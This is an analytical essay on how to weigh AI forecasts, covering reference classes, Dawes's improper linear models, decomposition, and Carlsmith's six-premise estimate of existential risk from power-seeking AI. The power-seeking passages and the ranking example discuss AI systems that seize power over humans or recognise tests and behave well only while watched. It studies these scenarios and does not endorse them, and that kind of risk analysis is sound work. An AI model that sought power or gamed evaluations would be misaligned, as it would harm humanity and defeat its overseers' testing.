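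Yudkowsky's 2010 essay explains why he trusts the outside view in some cases. Suppose a student planned to finish each of her last three assignments nine or ten days early, but finished only one or two days early each time. If she now plans to finish eight days early, it is safe to predict that she will finish one day early, because the new assignment resembles the past ones as closely as they resemble each other. Self-improving AI and farming are not alike in this way. People who disagree about AI can keep proposing rival classes, which he called "reference class tennis", and whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that it resembled their class. One writer had classed AI with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which supposedly have a 0% success rate. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a class, he would choose the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and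 expect enormous change.

Hanson replied in the comments that he had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's specific arguments and had never claimed that one extrapolation ended the discussion. He wanted to compare how well the concepts each side relied on, such as "intelligence" and "self-improving", had worked when other people used them.

Yudkowsky has the better case against treating three growth jumps as if they were as reliable a guide as a student's homework record. He proposes reasoning causally about how AI works instead, though he expected only weak and vague predictions from it. Nobody has checked that kind of reasoning on comparable events either, so rejecting Hanson's reference class does not make Yudkowsky's judgment more reliable.

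By 2021 the argument had become harder to follow because people were using the term "outside view" for so many things. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo listed examples he remembered from hundreds of conversations. They included extrapolating a trend, deferring to expert surveys, correcting for a suspected bias and distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of AI timelines appeared on both his outside-view list and his inside-view list. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. He worried that people were trusting the other methods because of the good reputation reference classes had gained from studies of forecasting, even though those studies had not tested the other methods.

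Kokotajlo wanted people to drop the term "outside view" and name the method they were using. One reviewer thought this was too strict and preferred to ask speakers what they meant. Another kept using the term because it distinguishes arguments based on patterns from arguments about mechanisms. For the official, naming the method and asking what speakers mean lead to much the same practice. If B says that the outside view is against fully automated AI research, she should ask which cases B has in mind and how many there are, and if B has no list, she should treat the claim as another intuition.

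### Can an event have no usable class?

The disagreement is sharper for human extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor say it has no usable reference class. They consider animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, and argue that none of these helps us predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

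The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock is more hopeful about finding base rates for unusual events. In 2015 no country had ever left the eurozone, but Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit could be classed as a failure of negotiations, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, all of which had happened before. He took the same view of the collapse of the Soviet Union.

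Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the difference is "a matter of degree, not kind", since analysts choose reference classes partly by intuition even for ordinary events. They place extinction from AI far beyond Tetlock's examples, which seems right. A Greek exit would have involved familiar institutions doing something new, whereas no past case includes anything like a superintelligent AI. The official's question about 2036 falls between the two. Scientific fields have often pursued distant technical goals, so a rough base rate for reaching one is worth having even though it could be wrong by a factor of ten.

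### "Nothing changes" and "the trend continues"

A forecaster without a good reference class may fall back on one of two common defaults, which lead to very different ten-year forecasts.

One default is to assume that things will stay as they are, and the other is to assume that they will keep changing at the same rate. Moore's law, for example, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 to 24 months. Under the first default, a chip in ten years will have as many transistors as one today, while under the second it will have between 32 and about 100 times as many. Over the same ten years, a quantity that doubles every year grows by a factor of about 1,000, and one that doubles every six months grows by a factor of about a million.

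A commenter on Yudkowsky's *The Weak Inside View* argued that computing forecasts should follow the trend by default. He said that people who planned for progress faster or slower than Moore's law had done badly, while people who just looked at the graphs had done well. He gave only a few examples, which are a reason to take trends seriously but don't establish how often following them works.

The trend is also a better guide than no change for scores on AI tests, up to a point. GPT-4 scored 86% on MMLU, double GPT-3's score, so a forecast of no change would have been badly wrong. But adding another gain of the same size would have given a forecast of about 130%, above the maximum of 100%. A trend can continue only on a measure where scores can still rise, and the forecaster has to choose that measure.

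A and B could each claim to be using a default. B might say that people have always been involved in AI research and probably still will be in 2036. A might say that AI systems have been taking over more of the work and probably will take over the rest. A's argument needs an extra step, because AI systems have to reach some threshold of ability before research can proceed without people, and nobody knows where that threshold is. B has to explain why a long period without an event makes it unlikely while the conditions behind it are changing fast. Davidson's results show a milder form of this disagreement. Counting calendar years gave 4%, and counting computing power, assuming its growth would continue, gave 15%.

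### Choosing classes in practice

The official can guard against reference class tennis by writing down her classes, and why she thinks they are relevant, before she looks up any rates. If she has already seen the rates, she can ask a colleague who hasn't to choose the classes. A and B could also agree on a list before either knows whom it favours. She should define each class tightly enough that two people would count the same cases, and include failures as well as successes.

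She should use several reference classes, since none has good data and also closely resembles AI. She should be wary of treating them as independent when they share members, as ambitious technologies and transformative technologies do. She should also report the range of estimates, because an average of 8% would hide that reasonable choices led Davidson to anything from 1% to 18%.

She can use even a range that wide to assess A and B. B's 1% is at the bottom of it. A would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 41 to get from 18% to 90%, and about 330 to get there from 2.6%. A may have some of that evidence, because a count of calendar years leaves out everything AI systems have learned to do since 1956.

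## Can a simple formula built from an expert's cues beat the expert?

So far the official has asked how far to trust A's 90%. She could instead ignore that number, ask A which cues matter, and combine them with a simple formula. In studies across many fields, such formulas have usually done at least as well as experts, even when nobody chose the weights carefully.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

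The psychologist Paul Meehl set out the comparison in his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, a specialist informally judges a case from the available information. In statistical prediction, a fixed rule based on past outcomes turns the same information into a prediction. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) explains that Meehl limited the comparison to questions with a short list of possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will break parole. He thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions.

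In the earliest study Meehl found, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave prisoners in Illinois one point for each of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

Burgess also compared his method with two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men. When the psychiatrists expected a man to keep to his parole, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, and Burgess was right 86% of the time. When they expected a violation, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, and Burgess was right 51% of the time. Adding up points did about as well as the better psychiatrist on each kind of prediction. It also gave a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists could mark a man as uncertain.

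Many more comparisons followed. Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and found that the formula almost always matched or beat the expert. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) by Grove, Zald and colleagues, covered predictions about human health and behaviour. It found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Recht also describes a 2006 meta-analysis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues, in which 52% of 48 comparisons favoured statistical methods, 38% were close and 10% favoured clinicians.

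The advantage can be larger in hiring. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues) found that accuracy fell consistently and substantially when people combined the information in their heads. According to the abstract reprinted by Decision Science News, using a formula improved predictions of job performance by more than 50%, even though some of the experts knew the jobs and organisations well.

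Recht argues that the rules of the comparison almost guarantee this result. Suppose the expert and the formula see the same data and are scored on average accuracy. For people with identical data, a single prediction gives the best average score, and past frequencies are the natural way to find it. The data give the expert no reason to make different predictions for those people. But this argument applies to the best possible rule, and past data reveal that rule only if the future resembles the past. It doesn't explain why a rule never fitted to outcomes would beat an expert.

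### Dawes's improper models

The psychologist Robyn Dawes collected evidence that such rules do beat experts. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, considered formulas of this kind:

score = w<sub>1</sub>z<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>z<sub>2</sub> + w<sub>3</sub>z<sub>3</sub> + …

Each z is a standardised cue, the number of standard deviations by which a case is above or below the average, and each w is the weight on that cue. A college grade average of 3.7 and a test score of 680 are on different scales, so adding them without standardising would make the grades almost irrelevant.

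A proper linear model uses the weights that best predict the measurable outcome, called the criterion, in past cases. The other kinds are improper linear models, because their weights are not fitted to outcomes. A model of the judge uses the weights that best reproduce an expert's own judgments, a method Dawes calls bootstrapping. In a random-weight model, someone decides only whether each cue should raise or lower the score, and a computer picks the size of each weight at random. In an equal-weight model, all the cues count the same.

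An equal-weight model can be very simple. A physician once challenged Dawes to predict how well the physician and his wife got on. Dawes proposed subtracting how often a couple argued from how often they had sex. In data on 42 couples, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, but only 2 of the 30 happy couples did.

Dawes collected five studies in which all these models can be compared. The figures below are correlations between predictions and outcomes, averaged over the judges or over 10,000 sets of random weights.

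| Outcome | Judges | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases | Fitted weights, same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in psychiatric patients | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by students at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
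| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

The model of the judge did better than the judges in every study, and a formula that weighted the cues equally did better still. Equal weights beat fitted weights on new cases in three of the four studies that compared them. In the ellipse experiment, the true values came from multiplying features, but adding the features gave values that correlated 0.97 with the true ones.

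The five studies are weaker evidence than they look. Graduate students, not experienced assessors, made both sets of grade predictions, and both sets covered the same 90 students. The admissions committee's correlation of 0.19 comes from only 23 of the 111 students, because the committee had changed its rating scale. A standard 95% interval for it runs from about −0.24 to 0.56, which includes the 0.48 for equal weights. The committee had also rejected the applicants it rated lowest, which tends to reduce the correlation among the rest.

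The psychiatric study is more convincing because it had 861 patients and 29 clinical psychologists. Only five of the psychologists beat equal weights, and none beat the fitted model. The gap between the average psychologist (0.28) and equal weights (0.34) was small, though.

Dawes knew of one published exception to the finding that models of experts' judgments beat the experts. A researcher had asked 43 loan officers which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt. On average, the officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and models of their judgments classified 72% correctly. After another researcher put the financial ratios on a more suitable scale, 72% of the models beat the officers whose judgments they were based on. The ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities, used alone, classified 80% of the firms correctly.

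### Why crude weights work

Dawes's explanation is that experts are good at choosing cues but bad at combining them. He cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded features of the biopsies, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that used the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival.

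Psychologists use the lens model to separate the sources of an expert's accuracy. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, give its equation:

r = G R<sub>e</sub> R<sub>s</sub> + C√((1 − R<sub>e</sub>²)(1 − R<sub>s</sub>²))

Here r is the correlation between the expert's judgments and the outcomes. G is how closely the expert's weighting agrees with the best weighting, R<sub>e</sub> is how well the best linear model predicts the outcome, and R<sub>s</sub> is how consistently the expert applies a weighting. The second term covers anything useful the expert knows that a linear model leaves out. Yu and Kuncel report that this term tends to be very small.

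Suppose G is 0.9, R<sub>e</sub> is 0.6, R<sub>s</sub> is 0.7 and the second term is zero. The expert's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.38. A formula that uses the expert's weights is perfectly consistent, so R<sub>s</sub> is 1 and accuracy rises to 0.54. The expert has learned something useful about the cues but loses much of the benefit by applying it differently from case to case.

Moderate changes in a formula's weights matter much less than reversing the sign of a cue. If two standardised cues, X and Y, are uncorrelated, a formula that counts Y twice (X + 2Y) still has a correlation of 0.8 with one that counts X twice (2X + Y). That rises to about 0.93 if the cues have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, as grades and test scores might. But X + Y and X − Y have a correlation of zero.

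Fitted weights can also do worse than equal ones because they reflect chance patterns in a small sample. Dawes suggests having 15 or 20 past cases for each cue before relying on fitted weights. Noisy outcomes can require many more. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, cites research on portfolios of 50 assets, where it would take about five centuries of data for supposedly optimal weights to reliably beat equal shares.

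Experts are therefore still needed, even given Dawes's finding. Someone has to know that lovemaking and fighting are relevant to a marriage and that rainfall in Nigeria, to use Harford's example, is not. A forum post, *The robust beauty of improper linear models*, describes choosing the relevant cues as the expert's real role. One commenter asked why anyone would still use such models when computers can easily fit better ones. The post's defenders replied that the models suit a new field with experts but little data. Much of AI forecasting fits that description.

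### Later tests on people and language models

Yu and Kuncel tested how much consistency is worth by itself. They used the records of 847 candidates for management jobs. Psychologists had rated each candidate on seven dimensions, such as leadership and motivation, and then given an overall rating. Supervisors had also rated how well the candidates did in the job.

Yu and Kuncel ran two simulations, each with 10,000 rounds. In one, each round applied one set of random positive weights to every candidate. In the other, they drew new random weights for each candidate, which removes all consistency. At a food retailer, the psychologists' overall ratings correlated 0.16 and 0.13 with performance in two samples. Using the same random weights for everyone gave average correlations of 0.34 and 0.24. Drawing new weights for each candidate gave 0.16 and 0.12, so the psychologists did about as well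 as someone who weighted the seven ratings at random each time.

At a financial company, the psychologists scored 0.17, well above the 0.09 for changing weights. Consistent random weights averaged 0.18, but with 231 candidates, an advantage of 0.01 over the psychologists is too small to mean anything. So random weights do not always clearly beat experts, though readers might conclude otherwise from Dawes's table. In all three samples, the cues were the psychologists' own ratings, so the formula still depended on their skill at observing people.

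Researchers now use language models in place of some human judges. These models may be more consistent than people, as *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) points out, and people tend to become less consistent as the number of cues rises. But the models can have as much trouble as people do combining information. In a test reported in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025), GPT-5 Mini estimated distances in a maze almost perfectly from a text description and much less accurately from an image. When it had both, the image still influenced its answer too much.

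*Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026) found that people and language models were both inconsistent when assessing disability. Neither group's decisions about who should receive benefits had a statistically significant relationship with its own ratings of how well the people assessed functioned. Other considerations may have influenced the decisions, but one would expect functioning to influence them too.

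A formula can also improve a language model's judgments. *JudgeProfile* (2026) treats a model's verdict on a piece of text as a weighted sum of attributes such as correctness and empathy. Telling a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to consider six important attributes raised its accuracy from 63.8% to 66.8%. Combining its ratings of the same six attributes in a formula with fitted weights raised accuracy to 68.6%.

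Companies also build automated judges that imitate experts. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, interviewed experts about their reasoning, turned their answers into written standards, and adjusted language models until they reproduced the experts' labels. Ordinary code adds up the scores, and the language models handle only the steps that need judgment, much as Dawes would recommend. On whether AI-written news answers were neutral, the automated judge scored 0.86 against the experts' consensus on F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. The paper is a company's account of its own method. Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative LLM Judges*, fit regression models to match human scores. Neither kind of agreement shows that the experts are right, so an automated copy of A would be no better validated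 than A.

### The broken leg

Experts sometimes know something that a formula leaves out. In Meehl's example, Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should lower the estimate to almost zero, while a formula that doesn't include injuries would still give 90%.

Meehl accepted that clinicians might notice such things, but he wanted their exceptions checked like any other prediction. Mistaken exceptions can outweigh good ones. Suppose that over 100 Fridays the formula always predicts a visit to the cinema and is right 90 times. An expert who overrules it on four Fridays, each time because of a real broken leg, will be right 94 times. If the expert also overrules it on ten ordinary Fridays because of some other persuasive story, the total falls to about 85, below the formula's 90. Yu and Kuncel suggest that this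 is typical, because real broken legs are rare and people think they have found one more often than they have.

Recent AI progress may be a broken leg, as A might argue, making seventy years without fully automated AI research a poor guide to the next ten. But this exception needs evidence of its own. A literal broken leg hardly needs testing because everyone has seen what it does to someone's plans, whereas nobody has seen what today's progress does to the chance of automating a whole field of research. A's confidence in the exception can't supply that evidence, because it is the same unvalidated intuition that the official started with.

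### When nobody can measure the outcome

The five studies in Dawes's table all had an outcome to check predictions against, but Dawes thought improper models were useful even without one. For example, a psychology department might want to admit students who will flourish professionally in the long run. It has no precise definition of flourishing, and even with one it would have to wait at least 20 years for the results. But it can reasonably assume that intelligence, past achievement and an ability to impress colleagues all help. Test scores, grades and letters of recommendation measure these, so the department can standardise the three and add them up. Otherwise the admissions committee would have to combine the same information by intuition, which has seldom beaten a formula where researchers could check.

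Applying this to AI is an argument by analogy. Dawes faced the objection that formulas might do worse on important long-range outcomes. He replied that the distant future is harder to predict by any method, and that he knew of no reason why formulas should lose accuracy faster than people do. His reply seems fair for graduate admissions, where high grades are unlikely to become a bad sign. It is less convincing in a field where a cue's meaning could change within a few years.

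Dawes's most practical example involves values as well as predictions. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard ammunition with a hollow-point bullet. They said it would be better at stopping someone from firing back, while opponents said it would cause far worse injuries. Both sides recruited ballistics experts and argued about particular bullets.

The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman put separate questions to the policymakers and to ballistics experts. The policymakers said what a bullet should achieve, and their answers gave three dimensions: stopping effectiveness, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. The experts then rated each bullet on those dimensions, but did not decide how much each dimension mattered. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the three equally. The resulting bullet had more stopping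 power than the one the police were using, and was less likely to cause injury than either that bullet or the one the police chief wanted. The city council and the other parties accepted it.

The equal weights mattered less than they might seem to. Dawes notes that all but eight of the bullets were inferior to some other bullet, meaning worse on either stopping power or harm and no better on the other. Any sensible weighting would have chosen one of those eight. Weighting the two equally gave a compromise among them, but nothing showed that it was the correct one, because how much an injury matters is a question of values. The most useful step was to leave ballistics to the ballistics experts and policy to the policymakers.

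### Ranking AI systems

The same approach could work for some decisions about AI. Suppose the official's agency has screened 40 AI systems and can afford further safety testing for only a few. No one can yet measure how much harm each system will do. The agency's experts agree on three cues that should raise a system's priority: how well it breaks into computers in tests, how often it violates instructions in tests, and how much access to other software customers will give it. The table shows invented scores for three of the systems, in standard deviations above or below the average of the 40.

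| System | Hacking ability | Violations | Access | Total, equal weights | Total, hacking counted twice | Total, access counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.8 |
| R | −1.0 | −0.4 | 2.0 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 4.6 |

P scores higher than Q on every cue, so P ranks above Q as long as the weights are all positive. R has by far the most access but scores lowest on the other cues, so it can finish first, second or third depending on the weights. If the agency can test two of the three systems, it should always include P. If it can test only one, it should never choose Q. The experts need to argue about the weights only to decide where R ranks.

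The ranking of R depends so much on the weights because its cues point in different directions. In general, weights matter more when cues are negatively correlated. If X and Y had a correlation of −0.5 instead of 0, the correlation between X + 2Y and 2X + Y would fall from 0.8 to 0.5. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) uses five components to score 37 language models on how well they can stand in for survey respondents. Switching from the default weights to equal weights barely changed the order, with a rank correlation of 0.99, but under another weighting the rank correlation was only 0.50.

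A dispute about a sign is more serious. One expert might take few violations as evidence that a system is safe. Another might suspect that the most dangerous systems recognise a test and behave well during it, so few violations should raise a system's priority. If the agency reverses the sign on violations and keeps equal weights, the totals become 1.0 for P, −0.2 for Q and 1.4 for R, which puts R first. P is also no longer certain to rank above Q, because Q would overtake P if violations counted more than two and a half times as much as each other cue.

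Even a simple cue can count in an answer's favor in one setting and against it in another. *JudgeProfile* reports that wordier answers were more likely to be preferred in one dataset and less likely in another. Researchers could discover this because both datasets recorded which answers people or models had preferred. The agency has no record of which AI systems turned out to be dangerous.

### Why the formula cannot settle A's claim

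The official's question, whether AI research will be fully automated by 2036, is harder because it concerns a single event. She cannot standardise a cue without the average and standard deviation from a set of cases. Even if she borrowed these from other technologies, the formula would give her a score such as 1.8, and she would need past outcomes to know whether that means 20% or 90%. Dawes defended his models as a way to choose the better options from a set, such as students or bullets, but the official has no set to choose from and needs a probability.

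She could describe fifty imaginary futures to A, with different amounts of computing power, funding and recent progress, and ask for a probability each time. Fitting weights to the answers would produce a model of A, which she could use to calculate what A would say about the real situation if A weighed the cues the same way every time. If the result were far from 90%, it would be worth asking A why. But consistency helps only if A's weighting is roughly right. If G in the lens model were −0.5 rather than 0.9, A's accuracy would be about −0.21, and applying the same weights perfectly would lower it to −0.30.

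A and B may also disagree about whether a cue should have a positive or negative sign. Suppose AI companies hire many more researchers next year. A could count this as a reason to expect automation sooner, since more people will be working on it, while B could count it as a reason to expect automation later, since companies close to replacing their researchers would not need to hire so many. Both interpretations are reasonable, and the better one might change as the technology improves. An equal-weight formula would have to give the cue one sign, and choosing that sign would decide part of the argument between A and B in advance.

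The official can get more from A's cues by applying them to a question with many cases. For example, she could list a hundred tasks in AI research and ask which ones AI systems will do without help by the end of next year. A could name three cues and say whether each makes a task easier or harder to automate. The official could add up the cues to rank the tasks immediately, and a year later she could check whether this ranking or A's own was more accurate. The hundred results would also be more than the 45 to 60 cases that Dawes's rule of thumb requires for fitting weights to three cues.

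## Does breaking a question about AI into parts improve the answer?

The official needs a probability for a single event, and a formula built from A's cues could not give her one. She could instead use what forecasters call decomposition, which means splitting the question into smaller ones, estimating each, and combining the answers by a stated rule.

Breaking a question into parts may help because people often know more about the parts than the whole. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, give the example of a proposed magazine about raising exotic animals. Most people would say they have no idea what its yearly circulation would be, yet they would reject both 100 million and 1,000. They could probably do better still by estimating how many people keep such animals and what share would subscribe.

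Errors in the parts may also cancel out. Suppose an estimate comes from multiplying six numbers, each of which is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.7. If all six numbers are too high by that factor, the product will be about 11 times too high.

### Experiments with known answers

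In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) tested with 151 students whether breaking a question into parts improves the answer. They asked about half the students each question directly, such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. They asked the others for figures such as the population, the share of people who smoked and how much each smoker smoked, and calculated the total from those.

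Each answer's score was how many times too high or too low it was. In one group, the median direct answer about tobacco was wrong by a factor of 103, and the median decomposed answer by a factor of 2.1. The gain was much smaller in the other two groups, whose direct answers were better to begin with. Across five problems and three groups, decomposition did significantly better in nine of 13 comparisons and worse in one. It helped most on the problems that students knew least about. It made almost no difference to estimates of the number of American families, which were already close.

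MacGregor and Armstrong suspected that decomposition helps mainly with very large, unfamiliar numbers. They recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and gave them ten problems. In the table, an error of 2 means a typical answer was half or twice the correct one.

| Quantity (US unless stated) | Correct answer | Error, direct | Error, decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
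| Bushels of wheat grown per year, worldwide | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Area in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
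| Circumference of a 50-cent coin in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Decomposition improved estimates of five of the six large numbers and worsened estimates of three of the four small ones. Half of these differences could easily be chance, but the result for Argentine immigrants was unlikely to be. People disagreed about each part of that problem as much as about the total, so decomposition had replaced one hard question with several equally hard ones and then multiplied the errors.

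Breaking a question into parts may help less when people choose the parts themselves. Armstrong and colleagues compared 11 people who broke two problems down themselves with 11 who received ready-made parts. Those who chose their own parts did worse on both problems, although the groups were too small to rule out chance.

These experiments are only a rough guide to forecasting AI. The participants were estimating quantities that somebody had already counted, and most of the big gains came on numbers in the millions or billions, where people have little sense of scale. A's 90% is not that kind of number. The condition that was not met in the estimate of Argentine immigrants matters more to the official. If A knows no more about the parts of the question than about the whole, the official should not expect decomposition to make A's answer more accurate.

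### A chain of six steps

Forecasters often break a question about whether something will happen into steps that must all occur. They multiply the probability of the first step by the probability of the second if the first occurs, and so on. With six steps, the answer is very sensitive to the probability given to each one.

| Probability of each step | Probability of all six |
|---|---|
| 65% | 7.5% |
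| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 53% |

If one person says 65% at every step and another says 90%, their final answers differ by a factor of seven, even though the disagreement at each step may seem mild.

Small errors largely cancel out if they go in different directions. Suppose a question has six steps and the right figure for each is 80%, which makes the right answer 26%. A forecaster who is 10 percentage points too high on three steps and 10 points too low on the other three will get 25%. A forecaster who is 10 points too low on all six will get 12%, less than half the right answer. The second pattern is a danger because the same person usually estimates every step, and a person who avoids high numbers will avoid them each time.

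### Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI

The best-known chain of this kind in AI forecasting has six steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) used it to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power over people. He focused on systems that make and carry out plans, model the world well enough to represent what they could achieve by gaining power over humans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion.

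His first premise is that such systems will become possible and affordable to build, and he gave it 65%. Each later figure is conditional on all the earlier premises being true. The second premise is that there will be strong incentives to build the systems. He gave it 80%, leaving 20% mainly for the possibility that collections of specialised tools would do the work instead. The third is that building systems that would not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building systems that would do so but still look attractive to deploy. He gave it 40%, partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment.

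He thought it 65% likely that some deployed systems would then seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage. He put the chance of this leading to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity at 40%, because $1 trillion is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina and people might still regain control. He was 95% sure that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Multiplying these estimates by those for the earlier steps gives about 5%.

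Carlsmith called these figures unstable. Choosing low or high probabilities for the premises gave him results from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, without saying which probabilities had changed. Modest changes would be enough, since raising the probabilities of the third and fifth premises from 40% to 57% each would double the result.

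Twelve reviewers put their own figures into the argument, and their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the premises to superforecasters, who made individual forecasts, discussed them and updated them in May 2023. Carlsmith reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). The table compares them with his own figures and those of two reviewers, Daniel Kokotajlo and the philosopher David Thorstad.

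| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 77% | 75% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 75% | 0.1% |
| 4. Power-seeking causes over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 30% |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% | 95% | 0.5% |
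| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% | 44% | 0.00002% |
| Overall estimate they gave | 5% | 1% | 65% | 0.00002% |

Breaking the question into premises makes it much easier to see where these people disagree, though it did not resolve their disagreement. Kokotajlo and Thorstad gave nearly the same probabilities for the first and last premises. When all the premises are multiplied together, their results differ by a factor of about two million, and most of that gap comes from their disagreement over whether safe systems are much harder to build and whether humans would lose control permanently. The superforecasters thought the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did, but they were less worried because they expected people to prevent or contain the damage.

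The superforecasters also disagreed with Carlsmith about the last premise, which he considers largely a question of ethics. If the official used his 95% for that premise and the superforecasters' figures for the other five, the product would rise from 0.2% to 0.5%. She can therefore keep most of this disagreement about values separate from the forecast.

Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how much to defer to their numbers on such long-range questions. The list of premises has also changed. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) uses a similar set of claims, including one that some AI systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use.

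### How a chain can mislead

Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 21 percentage points above the product of his figures, and the superforecasters' overall estimate was five times the product of theirs. Some of the superforecasters' gap may be statistical, since the product of several medians need not equal the median of everyone's products. Another possible reason is what Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple stage fallacy, making an event look unlikely by dividing it into many stages. Carlsmith discusses three ways this can happen.

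When people estimate the chance of each step, they may fail to imagine that the earlier steps have occurred. Suppose AI companies are equally likely to be careless or careful, and each of six steps has a 90% chance if they are careless and a 40% chance if they are careful. Before anything happens, each step has a 65% chance, and multiplying these gives 7.5% for all six. But if the first five steps have occurred, the companies are almost certainly careless, and the sixth has a chance of about 89%. The correct chance of all six is about 27%, the average of 53% if the companies are careless and 0.4% if they are careful.

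People may also be reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so each added step lowers the estimated chance of catastrophe. The effect reverses if survival is the outcome that requires every step. Someone who gives each of six steps a 65% probability will put the chance of catastrophe at 7.5% if catastrophe requires all six, and at 92.5% if survival does. One of Carlsmith's reviewers, the AI researcher Nate Soares, thought survival was the outcome that needed many things to go right.

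The third problem is that the outcome may happen in a way the premises leave out. Somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in Carlsmith's second premise. Carlsmith accepted that the product of his probabilities was therefore a lower bound, and said he would probably add a percentage point or two. The superforecasters also answered a broader question with fewer steps. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives about 2.4%, although some of the increase must come from the extra 130 years.

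A shorter argument can err in the opposite direction by leaving out a necessary step. If that step has a 50% chance, the answer is twice as high as it should be. Listing many routes to an outcome can also make it seem more likely, because each route brings a vivid story to mind and people find it hard to assign any of them a low enough probability. Twenty independent routes with a 2% chance each give a 33% chance that at least one occurs. If the right figure is 0.2% each, the chance is only 4%, and few people can intuitively distinguish 2% from 0.2%.

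Carlsmith tried to check for such effects by rewriting his argument with three premises, and by restating it as an argument that things will go well. Every version gave a catastrophe risk of about 5%. This is weak reassurance, because he had grown used to the original premises and deliberately kept his figures consistent. A better test would follow Armstrong and colleagues and randomly give some people the long version and others the short one.

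### Ranges in place of single figures

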